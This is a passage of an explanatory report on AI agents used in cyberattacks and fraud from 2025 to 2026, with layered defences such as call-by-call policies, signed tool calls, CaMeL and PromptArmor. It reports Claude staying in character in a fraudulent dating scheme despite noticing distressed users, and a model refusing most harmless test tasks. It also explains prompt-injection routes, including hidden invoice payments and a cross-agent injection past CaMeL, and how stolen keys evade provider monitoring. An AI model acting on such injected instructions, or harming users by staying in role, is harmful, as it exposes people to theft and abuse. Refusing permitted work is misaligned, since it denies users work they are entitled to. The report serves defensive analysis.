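Anthropic did not report how often this happened, but even a modest amount of extra checking greatly reduces how many targets one person can handle. An agent that works for two hours and needs five minutes of review allows one supervisor to run 25 targets:

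1 + 120/5 = 25

If the supervisor has to spend another 15 minutes testing the agent's claims, the number falls to seven:

1 + 120/20 = 7

An agent's accuracy therefore affects how far an operation can scale as well as whether it succeeds. Software can check some of the agent's claims without a person, such as a claim that a stolen password works. Judging whether a document is really secret is harder to automate.

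The human approvals also let the operators control the risk of exposure when deciding whether to attack a system, use stolen credentials or remove data. A spy might want to make these decisions personally even if the agent were perfectly accurate. Graham told the hearing that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator", but the public evidence does not show how many approvals were needed because the agent made errors and how many the operators preferred to keep.

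Anthropic nonetheless called GTG-1002 the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop more cautiously that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". In the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security used the words "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fit the evidence better than Anthropic's description.

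### The researchers' objections

Many security researchers doubted the report. Their most practical complaint was that it contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report offered defenders nothing they could act on. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

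Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and other partners. That helped those partners, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had happened. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since its report recommended that security teams use AI for defence.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the operation but wanted much more detail. She asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable the results were. The worked examples partly answer her question about human involvement, but Anthropic did not say whether they were typical.

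In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" and everyone else so much less. The report's figure instead estimates the share of the work that AI did, including work that failed, so an agent could do 90% of an operation that achieved nothing.

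Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that so rarely succeeded. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, or three to five intrusions among 30 targets. Nobody can say whether this is low without a comparable campaign run by people. The attackers chose their targets deliberately, including some large companies and government agencies, while the August extortionist looked for organisations that were easy to enter. The less autonomous operation may therefore have affected more victims only because its operator chose easier targets.

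A low success rate also matters less when each attempt needs little human attention. If the approvals took 4 to 60 hours in total and produced four intrusions, each intrusion took an average of 1 to 15 hours of approval time. This excludes the time the attackers spent on checking and on the framework, but it suggests why they might accept many failures.

There were also doubts about who was responsible. As evidence for its attribution, Anthropic cited the attackers' infrastructure, their choice of targets and their working hours, which included a break for a Chinese holiday. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. China's embassy told The Wall Street Journal that cyberattacks are hard to trace and that the United States was smearing China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely watched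 American model when they could run one privately, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

### What later evidence settled

Tentler's main doubt, that honest users could not get such results, is now hard to defend. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. Of the vulnerabilities it reported, 82% were valid, so its claims still needed checking. But the test was run outside Anthropic, and the agent did much of what Anthropic had described.

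Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) points out that this report, unlike the one on GTG-1002, includes indicators of compromise. Those indicators come from later operations, however, so they cannot confirm the details of GTG-1002.

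The 80 to 90% figure remains Anthropic's own estimate. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, repeats it and also describes people as having moved from operating to supervising. But the memo analyses Anthropic's report and has no separate evidence about the intrusions. It calls the operation's impact unknown.

Later evidence supports the claim that agents can run most of an intrusion. It does not show how much of this campaign they ran, or whether human hackers would have broken into more of the 30 targets.

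### Integration instead of new techniques

Anthropic's report argues that the attackers' own development work went into connecting the model to existing tools, not into new methods of attack. It concludes more broadly that cyber capability increasingly comes from coordinating commodity resources rather than from technical innovation.

Beaumont's criticism supports the first part. He said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new" and that existing defences can detect the tools they used. Graham likewise told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The critics found the operation less impressive for this reason, but Anthropic found it more worrying because other groups can obtain the same tools.

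Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared GTG-1002 with other attackers in an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, against a median of 16 per account. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how its framework linked techniques into a continuous operation.

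The technique count is good evidence that variety did not set GTG-1002 apart. The score is weaker evidence that integration did, because Anthropic designed the scoring system after investigating the operation and the score also includes the seriousness of the attacker, the model's contribution and the potential impact. A state-backed group that broke into government systems would score highly even with a clumsy framework.

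The broader conclusion also omits the model's contribution. The 2024 hacking tests by Fang and colleagues showed that good integration does little for a model that is not capable enough for the task. In its web article, Anthropic acknowledges this by listing three developments that the attack relied on: more intelligent models, their ability to work in a loop, and access to tools. To separate their effects, researchers would need to run the same framework with a weaker model, and the same model without the framework. Anthropic has published no such comparison for GTG-1002.

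Old techniques can still do a lot of damage when defenders are slow. Coates cited Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers could begin mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five. An agent can use those 27 days to try familiar attacks on many organisations without needing new ones. The IAPS memo predicts that such agents will exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, rather than make strong security controls obsolete.

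Integration is also expensive the first time. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one, but Klein's account of the framework implies that GTG-1002 needed skilled developers before it could save any labour. If the framework takes *F* hours to build and each target then takes *s* hours to supervise, the average human time per target for *n* targets is

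F/n + s

Suppose the framework took 400 hours to build and each target takes two hours, the upper end of the approval estimate. The average is then about 15 hours per target for 30 targets and just over three for 300. The attackers save the most time by reusing the framework across many targets, and a group that gets one from someone else avoids most of the 400 hours. According to Anthropic, by September 2026 publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built.

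## 2026: orchestrated misuse spreads to many kinds of actor

GTG-1002 had state backing and people skilled enough to build their own framework. In 2026, Anthropic described other spies, extortionists, a group that included two university students, and a lone activist using similar methods. Google described criminals and state-backed hackers doing the same. Both companies described individual cases in detail, but neither showed how common such cases are.

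### 832 banned accounts

The broadest data come from Guru and colleagues, who in June 2026 analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger set of bans because they knew enough about each one to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques.

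They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that a user scores 0.9 for threat and 0.8 for the model's help in writing malware, but has no known victim. Multiplying and averaging give very different results:

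0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.57

Addition keeps this user from being overlooked, which suits a company deciding whom to investigate. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, first half-year | 33.5% |
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, second half-year | 56.1% |
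| Used AI to develop malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Used AI to move from one machine to others in a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |
| Misused Claude Code | 80% |
| Correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score | r = 0.28 |
| Correlation between number of techniques and risk score | r = 0.27 |

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is too large to be chance. If the accounts split about evenly between the two half-years, random variation would explain a difference of only about 7 percentage points. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Automated data theft rose by 6.2% and searches for user accounts inside a network by 8.9%, while development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit their view that more attackers were using AI during break-ins as well as to prepare for them.

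In their first key finding, the researchers also claim that the number of such attackers is growing. The 832 accounts cannot show this, because the researchers selected them for detail and did not publish the total number of bans.

The correlation of 0.28 means that technical skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Guru and colleagues first removed skill from the score to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. The weak correlation suggests that an unskilled person can now get a good deal of dangerous help. But the sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch, and skilled attackers are probably better at hiding.

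The type of access did not predict risk either, as people who used the chat assistant, the API or Claude Code had statistically indistinguishable scores. That is surprising if agents matter as much as Anthropic believes. One explanation is that people who only used the chat assistant had to leave a detailed record of malicious activity to be included in the sample, so the comparison is between well-documented offenders. It cannot show whether giving an agent to an ordinary criminal makes them more dangerous.

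### Does orchestration mark out the most dangerous attackers?

Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, which means linking a model's steps into one continuous operation, now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

The data on the 832 accounts do not test this conclusion. They record which techniques each account used but not how the user connected them because, as the researchers point out, ATT&CK has no category for an agent that runs several stages of an attack without instructions. The evidence for orchestration comes mainly from one case, GTG-1002, and from a score that Anthropic designed.

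The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. Part of this link may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues write that they give such techniques the heaviest weights. They report no check for this like the one they made for technical skill. Work inside a network also doesn't require orchestration, because a person can do it by giving a model one instruction at a time.

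For a better test, researchers could label every account by how many steps the model took between human instructions. They could then compare the labels with a measure that isn't part of the score, such as the number of confirmed victims.

Anthropic's September report gives further reason to doubt that orchestration identifies the most dangerous attackers. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step of the operation. And if GTG-1002's methods have spread as widely as the report concludes, orchestration is becoming too common to set those attackers apart.

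### Four groups compared

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers it describes used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Four of the groups show how much the operations varied.

| Group | Targets | Speed | Work in parallel | What people still did |
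|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, with email stolen from at least eight | Agents rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | Separate automated workflows for phishing, malware and stolen accounts | Chose each target and adjusted the workflows |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Several large companies, and through them hundreds or thousands of their customers | From one stolen token to full control of a cloud account in about three hours | Ten cloud machines searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials | Set general goals and made the extortion demands |
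| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | About 50 organisations | More than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in one month | A lead agent directed many others, and 13 more collected documents on a schedule | Built the tools, read the results and took part in break-ins |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, with access gained to at least 14 | About a month | Sub-agents explored systems, reviewed code and checked findings | Chose the targets and published the stolen data |

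Public reports link GTG-20006 to the Russian state-backed group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and companies that make drones or drone parts. Security software often recognises malware by its resemblance to known samples, so attackers used to spend days reworking a program once it was detected. GTG-20006 had agents watch for detections, change the program and test it again until nothing flagged it. Anthropic argues that attackers could in theory do this faster than defenders can respond, but it published no timings.

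The group also ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. These jobs exploited the same convenience that refresh tokens give Ana, whose permission can last longer than the task she gave it for.

The ShinyHunters affiliates gave their agents much broader instructions. An operator, who often didn't understand the victim's systems, might supply a stolen credential and ask for any valuable data it gave access to. The agent then explored those systems, wrote the code it needed, and continued until it had finished. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

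That is roughly one set a minute, which an ordinary script could manage easily. The agents instead saved labour by working out how an unfamiliar system stored its tokens and writing the script. This might have taken a skilled person days for each new victim.

Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but the group is a poor example of beginners becoming dangerous. The two studied computing and communications, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group's agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock and kept records so that each session could resume where the last one stopped. Their automated searches covered many countries, but the members concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

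The activist behind GTG-50029 is the clearest case of one person doing work that used to need a team. Over about a month, the activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks. They then published services on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

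The activist broke into a third of the 42 targets, compared with at most about one in seven for GTG-1002, but political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than GTG-1002's targets.

In all four operations, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic did not report how long they spent on this, so agent hours per human minute cannot be calculated for any of the groups. In qualitative terms, GTG-20006's operators made every targeting decision, while the activist and the extortionists let their agents work for hours or days with little supervision.

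### A dating service staffed by models

The same division of labour appears in fraud. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic labelled GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States. It advertised its matches as human, but about three in four were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to send more messages.

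Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or 117 a minute. If a person needed 30 seconds to write each one, the total would be

2,360,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 19,700 hours

At 40 hours a week, the studio would have needed about 250 full-time writers. Even if half of the messages came from the customers, it would have needed more than 120.

The studio still hired people for work Claude could not do. Gig workers appeared on live video calls and followed customers on social media, which helped persuade doubters that the apps were genuine. When they sent messages, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker chose one. A third model edited the profile pictures. No single provider's model did the whole job, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues on combining models.

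No single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app, and the model had no information about the charges. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where a customer mentioned a serious illness or was in acute distress, Claude recognised possible harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Why attackers steal AI keys

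An API key lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Suppose a company accidentally leaves its key in a public app. A criminal who finds the key can sell it, use it to run agents that the company pays for, or make their own activity look like the company's. Anthropic calls these benefits loot, compute and cover.

The resale market is large enough to attract fraud. A group called GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) also describes a thriving black market, supplied partly by thieves who exploit weaknesses in open-source AI tools.

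Free computing is worth far more to a group whose agents run day and night than to someone who needs only a few short runs. The phishing and hacking experiments of 2024 cost no more than a few dollars per attempt on average, so free computing would save the occasional user little. SecurityBrief US reports a case from Google's research in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a token exposed on GitHub, switched on its AI services and asked for a larger allowance of graphics hardware.

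Stolen keys may be more valuable to an attacker as cover than for the money they save. GTG-50029 ran its whole campaign on stolen keys and switched between them, so that its requests mixed with those of the real owners. If a provider closes such an account, it cuts off a paying customer, and an investigator who traces the requests finds the wrong person. Spreading an attack over 20 keys also leaves only a small part of it in each account's records, which makes it harder for a provider to link the requests.

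Attackers can also get this kind of cover without theft. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used relay software to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another group tried a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which would let it keep replacing banned accounts.

Hijacking can also enable operator misuse when attackers steal keys that give them access to models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. This gave the group the credentials stored there, including keys for several model providers. The group then used those keys to run its own agents against the same company and others. It went on to attack about 30 AI companies in four days using much the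 same method.

The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never got. In all of these cases, the thieves took Anthropic keys from customers without breaking into Anthropic itself. A company that doesn't treat its AI key as sensitive may therefore be giving strangers the means to attack someone else.

A stolen key stops working once the owner notices and replaces it. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Attackers who want longer access have to keep getting new keys, which may be why some steal them in bulk. In March 2026, criminals known as TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to many companies' models. Google warned that the incident could expose a large number of AI keys.

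### Ready-made attack frameworks

GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used free frameworks like PentAGI, which replace much of the development work that GTG-1002 had to do. People also use these frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays or permits someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

Google's reports show that attackers quickly began using such frameworks in real attacks. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen evidence of attackers using autonomous agents outside tests and advertisements. The closest case was APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, which told Google's Gemini model that it was trying out Hexstrike, a framework that connects a model to security tools through MCP. The group had Gemini analyse possible attacks on specific American targets.

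By May, Google had found a suspected Chinese-linked attacker using Hexstrike and a second framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a lasting record of the targets' systems and chose its next tool based on what it had found. Strix used several agents to look for vulnerabilities and confirm them.

GTG-1002's operators had to check for invented findings themselves. The confirmation step automates that check, so one person can supervise more targets. GTG-50020's agents also retested each finding before adding it to a report.

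Google's September report described a criminal operation from the second quarter of the year. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the attackers broke into a cloud account, then took less than six hours to plan, build and launch a large campaign to steal credentials. CyberInsider reports that they combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for agents.

This gives a rough check on the cost of building a framework. In the earlier example, 400 hours of development led to an average of about 15 human hours per target. With six hours of development, and the same two hours of supervision for each of 30 targets, the average would be

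6/30 + 2 = 2.2 hours

A group like GTG-1002 would save less, because breaking into 30 chosen organisations is more complex than stealing credentials in bulk. But nearly all of what remains in this calculation is supervision, which self-checking agents reduce.

On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on how to recover from intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks. Two weeks later, Google reported that an AI framework had turned software flaws into working attacks on real targets by itself (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google subtitled its November report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

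A public framework has disadvantages for an attacker. Defenders can also download it, run it against their own systems and learn what traces it leaves. It also doesn't include a model, so most users still have to get one from a company that can refuse requests or close their accounts.

### Models on the attacker's own hardware

An open-weight model removes that dependence, because anyone can download it and run it privately. Anthropic's clearest example is a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and write the software, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant.

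The finished system runs on local models, so the intelligence service kept it when Anthropic banned the consultant. The consultant lost Claude's help with further development. A provider that finds such a project late can only stop improvements to it.

Criminals nevertheless worked hard during 2026 to get access to hosted models. They stole keys, pooled accounts and, in GTG-50020's case, attacked about 30 companies hoping to reach a model that Anthropic had not released. Xanthorox, a criminal service that Google investigated, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected to open-source tools through MCP servers. Its sellers had advertised it as a private AI built for hacking. Google disabled the accounts behind it and concluded that criminals were struggling to develop their own models.

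This suggests that hosted models were still better for difficult work, but the evidence is one-sided because attackers who run everything locally never appear in a provider's records. Google can find some of these attackers through Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins, but only after a victim asks for help.

### How much do agents add?

Someone could accept every case above and still doubt that agents have changed much. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It does not say how many people tried the same things and failed. Anthropic and Google also both have an interest in the subject. On the day Google released its November threat report, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which warned of a shift to autonomous attacks and promoted a Google product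 for stopping them.

Anthropic also has no baseline figures for what the same attackers would have done without Claude. It defines "uplift" as the extra harm an attacker does with AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were breaking into large organisations long before they had agents. The attacks in the September report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and Anthropic says none depended on an entirely new technique.

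The sceptic's best argument concerns the work that agents do not speed up. An extortionist has to choose a victim, break in, negotiate, collect the money and launder it. Suppose that breaking in takes 60% of the time and an agent makes it 20 times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall gain:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/20) ≈ 2.3

Even if the break-in took no time, the extortionist could handle only 2.5 times as many victims, because the other 40% of the work would be unchanged. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that people still handle choosing targets and making money, and that autonomy leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. It gives amounts for only two payments to the ShinyHunters affiliates, rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 that one affiliate claimed to have collected for reporting flaws to companies it had also robbed.

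Propaganda has a similar bottleneck, because automating the writing does not guarantee readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest.

Defenders also use agents. Google's Big Sleep finds unknown vulnerabilities, and its CodeMender repairs them. In the first case where Google believes criminals used AI to develop an attack on an unknown flaw, the company found the flaw before they could use the attack widely. Google worked with the software's developer to disclose the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack.

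Because the cases were selected, they cannot be used to estimate how common agent-run attacks are, but they still show what is possible. One person got into at least 14 organisations in about a month, which would be true even if many others had tried and failed.

Because the companies have a commercial interest, outside evidence is valuable, and there is a little. Microsoft independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that GTG-20006 used to reach travelling officials. Google's change of position also lends its findings some credibility. It reported in February that agents had not yet appeared in real attacks and in May that they had, though it had the same products to sell both times.

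The sceptic is largely right that there is no baseline for the skilled groups. Outsiders cannot tell how much GTG-20006 gained from its agents. The case for a large effect is much stronger for the lone activist and the dating apps, where the work far exceeded what the people involved could have done by hand. The activist might have recruited helpers and the studio might have hired 250 writers, but both would have cost more and involved more people who could have exposed the operation.

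How much the bottlenecks matter depends on what the attacker wants. A spy has no ransom to collect, and an activist who publishes private data has finished the job. The people in the activist's search engine suffered the harm whether or not anyone made money from it. For extortionists, cheaper attacks can also increase the number of victims without increasing the payoff from each. An attack is worth trying when

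q × V > c

where *q* is the chance of being paid, *V* the payment and *c* the cost of the attempt. With a 10% chance of payment, an attack that costs $2,000 makes sense only against a victim who would pay more than $20,000. If agents cut the cost to $200, a victim who would pay $2,001 becomes worth attacking. Anthropic makes the same point when it says that cheaper operations make previously marginal targets viable.

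That also limits how much defenders' agents can help. Big Sleep can find a flaw and CodeMender can write the repair, but somebody still has to install it, and Verizon's figures showed that organisations can be slow to do so. The businesses that have only recently become worth attacking are mostly small, and small businesses are the least likely to have a security team to install repairs.

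## 2023 to 2026: where automated misuse can be stopped

In 2023, OpenAI guarded against harmful third-party plugins mainly by reviewing them before ChatGPT users could install them. Function calling then let developers connect a model to any service without such a review. Since then, limits have been added at different stages of a tool call, from the model to the service it calls.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop | What gets past it |
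|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | The conversation so far | Openly harmful requests | Disguised requests, and harmless-looking parts of a harmful job |
| The provider's monitoring | Traffic across an account | Repeated or recognisable abuse | Work spread over stolen keys or several providers |
| Permissions in the orchestration code | Every call before it runs | Calls outside the owner's policy | An owner who means harm |
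| Authorisation at the tool | The caller's credential, arguments and earlier calls to that tool | Calls the tool operator forbids, whoever built the agent | Permitted calls with a bad purpose |
| The receiving service | The accounts and requests that reach it | High volumes and known attacks | Slow, ordinary-looking requests with a valid credential |

### Refusals, monitoring and verified access

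Refusals also hinder honest users. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test built around prompt injection. They suspect that the model recognised the test and became cautious, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. They also found that the model completed 69% of the tasks in the simplest set-up, which is hard to reconcile with 52 refusals unless that count includes refusals in other set-ups.

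A provider can look for misuse across multiple conversations. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. The company is also developing ways to detect misuse that involves MCP servers and attacks that run for many steps without human involvement.

Many security requests are harder to judge, because attackers and defenders both ask a model to look for weaknesses in a network. Anthropic sends the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people doing defensive work keep using the models. This is more precise than refusing everyone, but it makes a stolen key more valuable if it belongs to a verified company. It may also favour employees of established security companies over independent researchers, who can find it harder to prove what they do.

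### One policy, call by call

Suppose Ana's employer gives her assistant tools for reading invoices and making payments. A typical OAuth scope can grant or withhold the power to pay, but takes no account of who receives the money. *Attribute-based access control* decides each call separately, using facts about the agent, the tool, the arguments and the circumstances. An invented policy might read:

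```text
For agents with the role "accounts":
  ALLOW   read_invoice
  ALLOW   pay   if the bank account is on the approved list
                and today's total stays within 5,000
  REVIEW  pay   if the bank account is not on the approved list
  DENY    everything else
```

Here is how it would handle five calls in one day:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read invoice 311 | Allow |
| Pay 1,800 to the paper supplier's usual account | Allow |
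| Pay 1,800 to an account that appears only in invoice 311 | Wait for a person to approve |
| Pay the paper supplier another 4,000 | Deny, because the total would reach 5,800 |
| Add an account to the approved list | Deny |

If an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a new account, the model may well follow them. The payment is still held for approval, because the approval rule depends on the account number and not on why the model requested the payment.

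Small changes to the policy would weaken it. If it listed supplier names instead of account numbers, an attacker could keep the name and change the account. If the agent could edit the list, it could add the attacker and then pay them. Without the daily total, it could split one large payment into many small ones. Even the full policy would allow a false invoice for 900 from an approved supplier, and it relies on the reviewer checking the new account.

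*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for enforcing such policies. A small program running alongside the agent sends each tool call to a central server, which allows it, denies it or holds it for review. The server can decide by applying fixed rules, querying a language model or asking a person. Rules can also refer to earlier calls in the session, so a company could let an agent read customer records and send email, but forbid it to email an outsider after reading the records.

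Adding AgentGuard takes about ten lines of code, and it comes with adapters for LangChain, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Luo and colleagues report no attack tests or measurements of delay, and their paper does not establish how many attacks AgentGuard would stop or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt.

### Signed calls and checks at the tool

A tool operator may not want to rely on checks in somebody else's agent. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that attaches a digital signature to each call, covering the caller, the operation, its arguments and the policy that applies. Software at the tool verifies the signature and the policy before anything runs. Similar checks protect prompts, data and the stored record of the conversation.

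A forged, altered or replayed call fails the signature check. A hijacked agent still signs its calls correctly, so protection against prompt injection comes from the policy. In one example, an agent with a valid signature requests a credentials file, and the policy blocks the request because of the file's name.

Policies from different parts of an organisation combine by intersection. If two policies allow the sets of operations *R₁* and *R₂* and forbid *D₁* and *D₂*, the combined policy has

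R = R₁ ∩ R₂

D = D₁ ∪ D₂

and takes the stricter of any numerical limits. If Ana's company allows payments of 5,000 a day and her department allows 2,000, her agent's limit is 2,000. Adding a policy can therefore never widen an agent's permissions. But a missing policy adds no restriction, so a rule that the company forgot to write protects nothing.

Rajagopalan and Rao ran 174 test cases, including imitations of the attack on GitHub's MCP server. The system blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. For a tool on the same computer, the checks added less than a millisecond per call. An optional check by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds per call, or 3 to 10 seconds over 20 calls.

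The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the 174 cases come from only 11 attack patterns, repeated with variations and in different frameworks, and the researchers chose both the attacks and the policies. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security. The test is good evidence that the software enforces a correct policy quickly. The larger burden is probably writing that policy, which Rajagopalan and Rao leave to the organisation.

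### CaMeL: planning before reading

Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL, a design first published in 2025, tries to stop hostile text from changing the agent's plan at all. It uses two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions but none of the outside data, and writes the whole plan as a short program. If Ana asks for a summary of her meeting notes to go to Ben, the plan might be:

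```python
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("ben@example.org", summary)
```

A second, *quarantined* model reads the notes but has no tools. Hidden text in the notes could spoil the summary, but it could not add another email, because the program had fixed the steps before either model saw the notes. The software running the program also tracks where each value came from and can apply policies to it, such as a ban on sending private data to strangers.

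Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which a lead agent hands work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with CaMeL's data policies switched off so that only the fixed plan protected the agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
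| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that beat CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the applicant database could not change the plan of the agent that read it. But the lead agent pasted the resulting summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The multi-agent version prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

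The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks without attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The multi-agent version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent had to write its plan before seeing the data. If Ana says "do whatever Ben's email asks", for example, the right steps depend on an email the agent has not read when it writes the plan.

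Newer models may still need CaMeL, even though two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9% average. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) took 40 attacks that had all failed against the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and had another model rewrite them. The new versions stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding one. With no defence, 17.5% of them succeeded.

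CaMeL let through one of the 40 rewritten attacks (2.5%), but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads them, three attacks got through and the agent completed 36 tasks. The difference of two attacks is too small to show which defence is safer, but the difference of 25 tasks is large. On this evidence, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant like Ana's. A company whose agent can move large sums might accept fewer completed tasks with CaMeL, because its protection does not depend on a model detecting an attack.

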